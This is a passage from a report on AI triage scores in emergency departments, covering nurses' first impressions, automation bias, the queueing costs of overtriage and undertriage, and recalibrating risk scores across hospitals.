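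Looking well was even less reassuring among patients with vague complaints. In *Physician's First Clinical Impression of Emergency Department Patients With Nonspecific Complaints*, Beglinger, Rohacek and colleagues (2015) studied 1,278 such patients in Basel and Liestal, with a median age of 81 and vital signs in the normal range. Twenty of them were having a heart attack, 34 had a stroke and 97 had pneumonia. At the best cutoff, 46% of those who died within 30 days did not look ill, compared with 70% of survivors, so the likelihood ratio of death for looking well is about 0.66.

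| Source of the ratio | Likelihood ratio for looking well | A 14% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Bingisser, death | 0.17 | 2.7% |
| Bingisser, intensive care | 0.23 | 3.6% |
| Illustration | 0.30 | 4.7% |
| Iversen, death | 0.56 | 8.4% |
| Beglinger, death | 0.66 | 9.7% |

With any of these ratios, the risk stays above 2%. The ratios are based on different outcomes and different definitions of looking well, so their range matters more than any single row. For an 85-year-old who "just feels weak", the nurse should probably use the ratios at the bottom of the table.

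Other studies also found that first impressions are informative, though their evidence is more about patients who look ill than those who look well. Malinovska, Pitasch and colleagues (2019), in *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients*, found that adding a rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 for looking ill to the vital signs at decision point D raised the AUC for death from 0.64 to 0.71. They suggest considering level 2 for patients with such a rating. Herzog, Jenny and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency department patients with weakness or fatigue*, found that physicians' ratings improved on the ESI in predicting acute illness and intensive care, but predicted acute illness less well in women than in men. The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because Malinovska's 948 patients come from the same project as Beglinger's, and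 Herzog's data come from two of Bingisser's three periods.

*The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports a cluster-randomized trial of a system that combines vital signs with a nurse's basic clinical assessment. Short-term mortality was no worse than under the traditional system, within the trial's margin, and the new system predicted death better. A hospital can therefore give the nurse's impression a formal role without obvious harm, at least when it is combined with vital signs.

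### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio assumes that the nurse's impression adds information the model doesn't already have. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that all of it is new. A medical student in Linz, Austria, recorded 18 visible details, such as posture, skin colour and clothes, about 1,506 patients at the triage desk. The most useful features for predicting urgency or admission were age, ability to walk, arrival by ambulance, lying on a stretcher, breathing pattern and whether the patient had brought a suitcase. Most models already include age and how the patient arrived, and many include breathing rate. If the patient looks well mainly because he is young and walked in, the model has already lowered its estimate of his risk for those reasons,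 and adjusting it for the nurse's impression would count them twice.

Some models use still more information. A tool that reads the triage note may already account for a phrase such as "comfortable, talking in full sentences", and the Taiwanese models used the nurse's own triage level. In the extreme case, where the score already includes everything the nurse can see, the risk stays at 14% even though the patient looks well.

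The opposite error is also possible. The closest available comparison is the Basel data on patients who had an urgent ESI level but looked well. Of the 490 patients at level 1 or 2 whom physicians put in the two healthiest-looking groups, three (0.6%) died within 30 days. At level 3, ten of 1,563 died, also 0.6%. Looking well was far more reassuring among these urgent patients than a ratio of 0.3 would suggest.

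Three deaths are too few to support a rule, and prompt treatment at level 2 may have prevented others. The ESI also assigns level 2 to patients with severe pain, few of whom die. But these figures show that a likelihood ratio measured in all patients may not hold among flagged ones. To measure the ratio in flagged patients, a hospital would need to record the nurse's impression alongside each flag and track the patients' outcomes.

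A flag can also come from a mistyped vital sign. If someone enters a breathing rate of 61 instead of 16, a healthy 30-year-old with a sprained wrist may get a very high score. The 14% then doesn't apply to him, and the remedy is to correct the entry and run the model again. Suppose that a fifth of the 617 flagged patients who look well have an error like this, and that their real risk is 0.14%, the same as for unflagged patients who look well. Correcting the errors would remove their flags, and the patients still flagged would have a risk of 5.8% instead of 4.7%.

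### If the nurse dismisses the flag

A nurse who ignored every flag on a patient who looked well would be right about 20 times out of 21, but she would leave 29 critically ill patients per 10,000 visits at a less urgent level than the score supported. The score flagged 160 critically ill patients per 10,000 visits in all. The other 131 looked ill, and she might have moved many of them up without it. The score could therefore help most with some of the patients who look well, although their flags are the easiest to dismiss.

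Experience won't necessarily correct her, because she sees many flagged patients who seem fine and usually doesn't hear about the one who went to intensive care that night. Sánchez (2026) makes a similar point about the Epic Sepsis Model in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had independently tested it. In an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have worked out either figure, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

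If staff dismiss the flag, the harm to the patient depends on the illness. A two-hour wait may make no difference with a slow infection, but it can delay antibiotics for sepsis or let more heart muscle die when a heart artery is blocked. Staff may also check on the patient less often during the wait, because he has been assigned level 3 and looks well.

### If the nurse obeys it

Moving a healthy person to level 2 disadvantages other patients, and it can also harm him. A doctor who sees "high risk of critical illness" is likely to look for a reason. The search may involve a cannula in the arm, which can cause bruising or infection, and a CT scan, which exposes him to radiation and sometimes requires an injection of contrast dye. The scan may show a harmless nodule that needs another scan in six months. He may also get antibiotics he doesn't need or spend a night in hospital, and the experience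 frightens him and his family.

The suspicion can also outlast the visit. If a nurse writes "possible sepsis" because the software recommended level 2, the next doctor may read it as a colleague's clinical judgement. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label, so doctors are unlikely to catch the software's mistake more easily when it appears under a nurse's name.

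It is unclear how often false flags cause this kind of harm. The large studies comparing models with triage scales used records of past visits, in which no nurse saw the model's flags, so the flags could not have affected care.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, explains a clean way to measure it by counting the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. In a triage version of this test, a nurse would choose an acuity level, see a deliberately wrong recommendation and choose again. Limited searches found no such experiment on triage nurses.

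The best-known medical evidence comes from mammography. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
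|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell by almost half. But the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

I would also be wary of applying these percentages to triage because the radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a triage nurse soon learns that most flags are false alarms. That should make her more likely to dismiss them. Automation bias seems more likely when the tool recommends a triage level, because the recommendation often matches what she would have chosen anyway and so she comes to trust it.

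Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends a good deal on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, since reading mammograms is part of their job.

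The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A triage screen that lets staff accept the recommended level with one click but requires a written reason for any other level would probably also lead to fewer corrections, especially when there is a queue.

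Training may not be enough to keep physicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. Sánchez also reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

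Developers can instead have the software withhold its output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding output reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives. That is a bad tradeoff for a triage flag, whose main purpose is to prevent missed cases.

### Between obeying and dismissing

At a risk of around 5%, the sensible response is usually to find out more, starting with whatever is quickest.

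The nurse can first repeat the vital signs behind the flag, counting the breathing rate over a full minute. This catches typing errors and loose sensors. If a corrected reading puts the 71-year-old just under the threshold, that shouldn't reassure anyone, because his predicted risk would hardly have changed. A second reading from the same device may also be just as wrong as the first. Luo and Lu note that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin.

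An ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, takes a few minutes and can show some heart attacks. Blood tests cover other possibilities. Suppose that a set of quick tests detects 90% of the critically ill patients and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Among the 617 flagged patients who look well, the results would be:

| Result | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
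| Abnormal | 26 | 29 | 47% |
| Normal | 3 | 559 | 0.5% |

With an ideal test, a normal result would lower the patient's risk to roughly that of any other patient who looks well, and an abnormal one would clearly justify a bed. Real tests are less conclusive. An ECG provides little information about sepsis, and the first blood test for heart damage can be normal early in a heart attack.

*Capillary lactate as a tool for the triage nurse* reports on a score that uses a fingertip blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The patients, all at one hospital, already had signs of widespread inflammation. Expected 28-day mortality was between 19% and 67% for those with a raised score, but still 6% for those who scored zero. The nurses did not tell the doctors the lactate result, so the study can't show whether acting on it helps.

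A doctor can also see the patient early. Basel's emergency department pairs a triage nurse with an emergency physician, and the two agreed moderately well on how ill patients looked. A second glance alone therefore adds little if the nurse already thinks the man looks fine. The doctor helps more by asking about last night's fever, examining the man's chest and deciding which tests are worthwhile.

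If nothing turns up, the patient can wait, with a set time for his next check. Illness tends to progress, so a second check can help show whether the flag was right. Denmark's formal triage system already sets checks every 15 minutes for orange patients, every hour for yellow and every three hours for green. A flagged patient who looks well could go to the waiting room with a check due in 30 minutes and a named person responsible for it. If his breathing rate has risen from 22 to 28 by then, he moves up in priority even if he still looks well. The weakness of this plan is that nobody may be free to do the check on the evenings when it matters most.

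I think this order is reasonable, but it has not been tested. It should also change with the predicted risk. A man with a predicted risk of 40% still has a risk of about 17% after accounting for how well he looks, and he should have a bed while the tests are done.

Doctors and nurses may feel pressure to test a flagged patient more than necessary. Sánchez points out that a clinician could face a legal claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. That this risk leads to unnecessary testing is still a hypothesis. If a nurse disagrees with the score, a short note of what she checked and why she disagreed would at least give later staff more useful information than "AI said level 2".

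### Whether explanations help

Many nurses want to know why the software flagged a patient. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 emergency nurses in Shanghai. One said the main obstacle to trusting AI was not knowing how it reached its judgements. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who used an AI system and were free to override it. Nurses who found the system's reasons understandable viewed it more favourably, as did those who felt able to question it without blame. Neither study measured whether the nurses made better decisions.

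More trust is useful only if clinicians place it in the correct flags. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. Sánchez adds that explanations calculated after the prediction are approximations, including those from the Shapley method that TriageGO uses, and that different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same result.

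Still, an explanation can at least show the nurse what to check. If it lists "breathing rate 61", she can see the mistake at once. If it lists "age and kidney disease", she has nothing to remeasure and knows that the flag doesn't depend on a faulty sensor. The list isn't further evidence of illness, because the model has already used every item on it to calculate the score.

The wording of the software's advice may matter as much. The cancer study also cites evidence that telling clinicians what to do biases their decisions more than describing the evidence does. This is a reason to show "5% risk of intensive care or death" rather than only "level 2", as Kaiser Permanente plans to do. Asking the nurse to enter her own level before she sees the score would also help, because it preserves a judgement the score hasn't influenced.

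### Should a score be allowed to lower a level?

Some of these problems would be less dangerous if the score could only raise a patient's level, so that the nurse's level 2 would stand however healthy the record looked. Denmark's system has a similar rule for nurses' own judgement. A nurse can move a patient one category above the formal result, but nobody can move the patient below it until a physician has seen them.

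The case for such a rule is strongest when the patient looks ill and the record looks fine. The nurse can see sweat and grey skin, which the model's inputs usually don't include. A reassuring score may also make people less watchful. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing flag can mislead people as well as a false one.

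The drawback of a raise-only rule is that disagreements can only add patients to the urgent levels. In Raita and colleagues' data, using the neural network's flags alone, rather than combining them with the nurses' flags, would miss 69 more critically ill patients but avoid more than 40 false flags for each additional patient missed. By that arithmetic, a hospital that accepts 32 false flags per patient found should let the network lower levels too.

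I don't find that convincing for level 2. The calculation counts only intensive care and death, so it leaves out patients who need urgent treatment but recover quickly. It also leaves out whatever the nurse saw in those 69 people. Within levels 3 to 5, though, a patient who has a low score and looks well could reasonably move from level 3 to level 4, and a raise-only rule would prevent that.

A better rule would let the score recommend a lower level only within levels 3 to 5, and only if the nurse agrees that the patient looks well. In the invented department, unflagged patients who looked well had a risk of 0.14%, compared with 0.9% for unflagged patients who looked ill. A flag on a patient who looks well should trigger a prompt check, and the patient should move to level 2 if the check finds a problem or the predicted risk is high. Hospitals that let nurses move a patient only one level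 from the recommendation would need to relax that limit, because a nurse who rechecks and corrects a mistyped breathing rate should be able to move a patient with a sprained wrist from level 2 to level 5.

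## What ranking errors do to the patient and to the queue

Ranking a patient too low harms them mainly by delaying care. The harm depends on how much longer the patient waits and how the illness progresses in the meantime. Researchers have measured the delay much better than its consequences.

### Late treatment

The most detailed figures come from the Kaiser study of patients with bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Sax and colleagues compared undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones, adjusting for age, vital signs, other illnesses, how they arrived and whether they had the typical complaint.

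| Minutes from arrival | Correct level | Level too low |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain: order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleeding around the brain: order for a blood-pressure drug | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Torn aorta: order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Torn aorta: order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Torn aorta: departure from the emergency department | 295 | 359 |
| Heart attack: order for an ECG | under 5 | under 5 |

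The heart attack patients lost almost no time because triage nurses in all 21 departments follow a protocol for getting an ECG quickly. Sax and colleagues doubt that a 2.4-minute delay before a scan matters for patients with bleeding around the brain, and the benefit of lowering blood pressure early is uncertain.

The delay for patients with a torn aorta is more worrying. Earlier studies put the death rate from a tear near the heart at 0.5 to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. If that rate held for the extra 64 minutes, undertriage would cause about 0.5 to 2 more deaths per 100 undertriaged patients with such a tear. But the study did not measure deaths, and triage may not have caused the entire delay. Fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta came in with chest pain. Patients with vaguer complaints are easier to undertriage and take longer to diagnose at any triage level, and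 statistical adjustment probably removes only part of that difference.

With other conditions, hours matter more than minutes. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* covers 6,170 older people. Those who took more than four hours to reach the ward had 44% higher mortality within 30 days, after adjustment for other illnesses and the time to surgery. The delayed patients already had more illnesses and scored lower on a mental test, so these differences may still explain some of the gap. A ten-minute delay in the queue should make little difference to a patient with a broken hip, but a swelling airway can close in that time.

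### Whether waiting costs lives

Studies of death and delay usually cover everyone who waits, whatever their triage level. The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) followed 6.7 million people who did not need immediate care. The odds of dying within 30 days of leaving the department were 1.6 times as high for patients who spent six hours there as for those who spent two, and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve.

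The analysis adjusted for age, long-term illness, complaint and many other factors, but it could not adjust for crowding or for a patient's need to see a specialist. One result suggests that these gaps matter. Among people who came about their eyes, the odds of death were 7.9 times as high at twelve hours as at two. Those who stayed twelve hours probably included people whose eye symptoms came from something serious, such as a stroke or a tumour, and the wait itself seems unlikely to have caused many of the deaths.

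Confounding can also make delay look safer than it is, because hospitals move their sickest patients fastest. *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found that patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. *The association between length of stay in the emergency department*, a Swedish study, found that longer stays were associated with fewer deaths among top-priority patients who were admitted, and with more deaths among patients who went home.

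Two studies tried to avoid this problem by using delays unrelated to the patient's condition. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated that England's target of treating emergency patients within four hours shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes and cut mortality by 14%. The target also led doctors to treat more intensively and admit more people, so shorter waits may not explain the whole effect. The economists reported on VoxEU that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those with the most extra admissions, though they did not regard that comparison as causal.

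Asheim, Nilsen and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emergency department delays on 30-day mortality in Central Norway*, studied 165,183 arrivals at one hospital in Trondheim. They recorded how slowly triage was running and how many top-priority patients had come in during the three hours before each patient's arrival, ending 15 minutes beforehand. Those conditions lengthen a patient's stay but shouldn't depend on how ill that patient is. An extra hour of stay changed the 30-day risk of death by 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.54).

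This result is less reassuring than it looks, because at the average risk of 3.4%, the upper end of the interval would mean one more death for every 185 patients delayed by an hour. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the English estimate, which implies a larger effect from a shorter delay. The settings differ a good deal. General practitioners had already seen most of the Norwegian patients, and those with certain heart attacks or broken hips usually bypassed the department. A smaller study, *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, also found no link between the delay before a doctor's first assessment and death in hospital.

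These averages don't establish what happens to an undertriaged patient. When a department is busy, triage gives urgent patients the next free places, so most of the delay falls on people who can tolerate it. If a study finds that crowding adds few deaths, the reason could be that waiting is harmless, or that triage protects the patients whom waiting would harm, in which case undertriaged patients lose that protection.

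Studies of undertriage itself have a different weakness. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) covered 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Physicians there entered a second triage level at the end of each visit. Patients whom nurses had placed too low by that standard had more admissions and critical outcomes than other patients at the same level. But the physicians already knew the outcomes when they chose the second level, so the result confirms that nurses missed sick people but can't show that undertriage made them sicker.

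### Moving one patient up

An acuity level matters to a patient only in relation to other patients' levels. If a department gave everyone level 2, it would treat patients in the same order as if it gave everyone level 3.

A simple model from queueing theory shows how much each patient gains or loses. Suppose one doctor treats two classes of patients, always taking urgent ones first but never interrupting a treatment. Let a be the share of the doctor's capacity that urgent patients use, b the share that all patients use, and W0 the average time a new arrival waits for the current treatment to finish.

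An urgent patient waits for that treatment and then for any urgent patients already in line. On average, the line holds a minutes of work for every minute that urgent patients wait:

Urgent wait = W0 + a × urgent wait = W0/(1 − a)

Any other patient also waits for the current treatment, for everyone already in line and for urgent patients who arrive later and go ahead:

Other wait = W0 + a × urgent wait + (b − a) × other wait + a × other wait = W0/((1 − a)(1 − b))

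When the doctor is busy 90% of the time (b = 0.9), the second wait is always ten times the first. The minutes below are based on an assumed W0 of six minutes.

| Urgent share of capacity (a) | Urgent wait | Other wait | Cost of leaving a sick patient in the lower class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × W0 (7 min) | 11.1 × W0 (67 min) | 60 min |
| 0.2 | 1.3 × W0 (8 min) | 12.5 × W0 (75 min) | 68 min |
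| 0.4 | 1.7 × W0 (10 min) | 16.7 × W0 (100 min) | 90 min |

If overtriage alone raises a from 0.1 to 0.4, truly urgent patients wait 50% longer because they share their class with people who didn't need to be in it. A sick patient wrongly placed in the lower class waits 100 minutes instead of 67, so overtriage also makes each case of undertriage more harmful.

It also saves no time overall. If treatments take equally long in both classes, the average wait across all patients is W0/(1 − b), or 60 minutes, in every row. When a is 0.1, moving one more patient up shortens that patient's wait by about an hour and adds the same amount in total to the other patients' waits. Less than a minute of that added time falls on urgent patients, and the rest falls on the lower class.

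These delays depend heavily on how busy the department is. If the same doctor were busy only half the time, W0 would fall to about 3.3 minutes, and a sick patient left in the lower class at a = 0.1 would wait less than four minutes longer.

### What real departments do differently

The formulas assume that patients arrive at random at a steady average rate, that nobody leaves, and that the doctor follows the classes strictly and takes patients within each class in order of arrival. More doctors shorten all the waits, but in the standard version with equal average treatment times, the lower class still waits 1/(1 − b) times as long as the higher class. In a real department, arrivals can exceed capacity for several hours in the evening. The queue then grows throughout the surge, and the formulas no longer apply.

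Staff don't follow strict priority either. Ding, Park and colleagues, in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, analysed more than 186,000 visits to four departments in the Vancouver area. When patients at levels 2 and 3 were both waiting, staff took a level 3 patient first 57.1% of the time. They generally favoured level 2 but also considered waiting time, so a level 3 patient who had waited a long time could go ahead of a new level 2 arrival.

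This softens the effect of a wrong level and may partly explain why undertriaged high-acuity patients at Kaiser waited only eight minutes longer, far less than the hour in the invented example. But Ding and colleagues found that waiting raised a patient's priority until about the Canadian scale's target time, which is 30 minutes at level 3, and did little to raise it after that.

Seeing patients out of order can also hurt those who are sick. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation* examined triage in 108 emergency departments and found a high rate of "inversions", in which sicker patients waited longer than healthier ones. Some departments sort patients by the kind of space they need as well as by urgency. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026) describes a Mayo Clinic field trial in which staff used a checklist based on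 triage information to decide where patients should receive care.

In Norwegian data, Asheim and colleagues found that each top-priority patient lengthened the stay of later arrivals by an average of 5.6 minutes, which totals more than an hour if twelve people arrive in the hours that follow. An overtriaged patient should delay others less, because top-priority patients need a lot of care, whereas a wrong level only changes the order in which staff do the same work.

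### The line between levels 2 and 3

Errors between other levels often make little difference. A patient assigned level 2 who should be level 1 still gets a room quickly, and staff can usually see that someone needs resuscitation. Confusing level 4 with level 5 should matter little where both go to the fast track. Hinson and colleagues merged the five levels into three groups for this reason.

The line between levels 2 and 3 matters more, because it determines who gets the next bed. In the large Kaiser study, Sax and colleagues found that the largest group of undertriaged patients, though at most a third of them, had received level 3 and should have had level 2. Fernandes, Mendes and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients*, studied patients in the top three Manchester categories at a Portuguese hospital. Within 24 hours of triage, 1,121 of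 them died or had a cardiac arrest, and 197 of those (18%) had been in the third category. Some of the 197 may have deteriorated without warning, and others would have died wherever they waited.

Those 197 were only one in a thousand of the patients in their category, which is why the line is so hard to move. Level 3 is so large that moving even a small share of its patients up can overwhelm level 2. In the Kaiser data, moving up one in ten level 3 patients would increase the number at levels 1 and 2 by about a third. If a score chose those patients badly, the ones it was right to move up would wait longer.

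### Fewer checks on the fast track

An error between levels 3 and 4 can harm patients even if they wait no longer, because it can change where they go and how thoroughly doctors investigate them. In *Emergency Care Efficiency vs. Quality*, Hao, Sun and Xu studied two departments in Alberta, Canada, where nurses could send patients at any level except 1 to the fast track. According to an earlier draft, *Emergency Care Access vs. Quality*, 15% of the fast-track patients were at level 2.

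Healthier patients go to the fast track, so a simple comparison would be biased in its favour. But nurses sent more patients there when the main area was relatively busy, so similar patients ended up in different places depending on when they arrived. The researchers used this variation to compare the two areas. They also sorted patients into three complexity groups by their chance of admission, predicted from triage level, age, sex and complaint.

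The fast track shortened the average visit by 0.89 hours and reduced the share of patients who left without being seen. It also raised the rate of return visits within 48 hours by 8.2% for high-complexity patients and 2.3% for medium-complexity patients. Patients at all three complexity levels had fewer laboratory tests, CT scans and medicines in the fast track, and high- and medium-complexity patients also got less of the physician's time. The same physicians worked in both areas on different shifts and had similar equipment, so less skilled staff are unlikely to explain these differences.

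A return visit is a much milder outcome than death, and the researchers' adjustments may have missed some effects of busy periods on patients. But the results fit a plausible explanation, which is false reassurance. A doctor who meets a patient in an area for minor problems expects a minor problem and looks less hard for anything else. The patient may be seen sooner than at level 3 and still be worse off. A patient who belonged at level 2 can be seen later and also get fewer tests.

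This matters for scores that use admission risk to separate levels 3, 4 and 5, as TriageGO does. In Alberta, patients with a low predicted chance of admission did well on the fast track, which supports using that prediction to choose fast-track patients. But a score that wrongly gives a patient a low admission risk could send them to the fast track when they need the main area.

### Overtriage as the safe error

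Trauma care has long treated overtriage as less harmful than undertriage. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites the American College of Surgeons' suggested limits for injured patients of 5% for undertriage and 25 to 35% for overtriage. Hinson and colleagues, however, argue that overtriage can have "equally harmful" effects because it diverts staff and space from the people who most need them, though they did not measure that harm.

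We can use the queue model to test both positions on the invented department with 10,000 visits and 200 critically ill patients. Suppose that the urgent patients are exactly those the score flags, b is 0.9, and every patient takes equally long to treat. The first three rows use thresholds of 10%, 3% and 1%, and the next two use lower ones.

| Patients flagged | Critically ill patients missed | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Average wait of the critically ill |
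|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 | 79 | 6 min | 62 min | 28 min |
| 1,140 | 40 | 7 min | 67 min | 19 min |
| 2,464 | 16 | 8 min | 77 min | 13 min |
| about 4,100 | 6 | 10 min | 95 min | 12 min |
| about 8,000 | fewer than 1 | 22 min | 217 min | 22 min |
| 10,000 | 0 | 60 min | – | 60 min |

Over a wide range, more overtriage helps the critically ill as a group. Going from 1,140 flags to 2,464 adds about a minute to each flagged patient's wait and ten minutes to each missed patient's, but it moves 24 critically ill patients from the slow class to the fast one. Flagging still more brings almost no further benefit, and eventually the urgent class becomes an ordinary queue. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that the two errors are equally harmful, or the claim that unlimited overtriage is safe.

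The table probably understates the harm of overtriage, because it assumes that a flag changes only the order of treatment. Hinson and colleagues point out that a patient's triage level also influences how many resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. If unnecessary tests on flagged patients raised the load from 0.90 to 0.92, the lower class would wait about 85 minutes instead of 67, even if *a* stayed at 0.1. The extra tests may also harm the flagged patients. The average covers only patients who later die or need intensive care, so it leaves out those in the lower class whose serious illness is treatable on a ward, and those who give up and go home.

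The harm from an error also depends on what care a flag leads to. At Kaiser, heart attack patients given too low an acuity level got their ECG as quickly as the others. An ECG takes a few minutes and needs no bed, so a department can offer one to many people who turn out to be well without delaying many others. Finding bleeding around the brain or a torn aorta usually requires a CT scan, so a false flag for either can put a healthy person ahead of a sick one in the scanner queue.

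## Why accuracy changes between hospitals, over time and between patient groups

How often a score ranks patients wrongly varies between hospitals, over time and between patient groups. *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies* cites a review which found that most machine-learning studies of triage used a single hospital and never tested the model anywhere else. External validation tests a finished model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data, which shows how much of its accuracy the model keeps there.

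### Three Korean hospitals

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, built a separate score at each of three large Korean hospitals and tested each score at all three. The scores add up points for age, vital signs and level of consciousness to predict death within two days of arrival in adults without injuries. The data cover visits in 2016 and 2017.

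The share of patients who died was similar at all three hospitals, between 0.5% and 0.7%, but the patients who died were very different.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: had a tumour, leukaemia or lymphoma | 74% | 9% | 5% |
| Deaths: alert on arrival | 71% | 44% | 28% |
| Deaths: nurse chose level 1 or 2 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| Survivors: average breathing rate | 19.0 | 16.2 | 20.9 |

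At hospital A, the typical patient who died had cancer and was still alert at triage, while at hospital C more than a third of those who died were already unconscious. Unconsciousness therefore adds 13 points to the score at hospital A and 40 at hospital C. Survivors at one hospital also had a recorded breathing rate almost five breaths a minute higher than survivors at another. This is probably due to differences in how staff count and record breaths, since a real difference that large would be hard to explain.

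These are the AUCs:

| Score built at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| Hospital B | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| Hospital C | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.930 |

All three scores did about equally well at hospital C, where the patients who died were easiest to recognize. Hospital A's score did better there than at hospital A. Hospital C's score lost the most accuracy, falling from 0.930 at hospital C to 0.885 at hospital A. Hospital A's own score reached only 0.913 on hospital A's patients, so a little over a third of the drop seems to come from those patients being harder to assess, and the rest from using another hospital's score. But each test set included fewer than 150 deaths, and the confidence intervals overlap.

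This was a fairly easy test, because all three hospitals were big-city referral centres using the same triage scale, and the researchers had converted their records to a common format. A hospital that buys a score usually has to deal with differences in the records as well. One hospital's nurses may pick "chest pain" from a list while another's type "CP since 6am", which a model trained on the list can't use. Missing values can also mean different things at different hospitals. If nurses skip the temperature for sprained ankles, a model trained on their records will associate a missing temperature with low risk. It could then underestimate the risk at a hospital where nurses skip the temperature because the patient is too ill to wait.

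Language models may be less affected by such differences. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found them more robust than conventional machine learning when the patients changed or data were missing.

### Same ranking, wrong percentages

A score can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still give the wrong risks. Suppose a score sorts patients into three risk groups and is perfectly calibrated at its original hospital, where 2% of patients have a critical-care outcome. At the new hospital only 1% do, but the scores are distributed the same way as before among patients with the outcome and among those without it. The AUC is then unchanged, but the predicted risks are too high.

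| Predicted risk | Home: ill / all patients | New hospital: ill / all patients | Actual risk at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 / 8,000 | 20 / 8,061 | 0.25% |
| 4% | 60 / 1,500 | 30 / 1,485 | 2% |
| 20% | 100 / 500 | 50 / 454 | 11% |

The AUC is 0.84 at both hospitals, but at the new one every prediction is about twice as high as it should be.

Recalibration corrects this by adjusting the predicted percentages without changing the model. The hospital runs the score on its own past patients and compares predictions with outcomes. It then estimates the calibration intercept, the constant to add to every patient's log odds. Here the intercept is −0.70, which roughly halves the odds and turns predicted risks of 0.5%, 4% and 20% into 0.25%, 2% and 11%. If the calibration slope isn't 1, the hospital has to correct that too. Neither correction changes the order of patients, so recalibration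 can't restore an AUC that fell when the score moved to a new hospital.

Recalibration does change which patients are flagged. With a threshold of 3%, the uncorrected score flags the top two groups at the new hospital, finding 80 of the 100 ill patients with 1,859 false flags. After recalibration, the middle group falls below the threshold, leaving 50 ill patients found and 404 false flags. Finding the other 30 took 48 false flags each, more than the 32 that a hospital accepts by choosing a 3% threshold. If its staff would still rather find those patients, they should lower the threshold instead of relying on a miscalibrated score.

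*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* tested a nine-item score for sick children from Uganda at two Kenyan hospitals, with admission rates of 8.9% and 4.5%. The AUCs were 0.826 and 0.784. At the original low-risk threshold of 8%, sensitivity was 93% at the first hospital but 81% at the second. Adjusting the intercept improved the fit, but the researchers also needed new thresholds to get a good balance of sensitivity and specificity.

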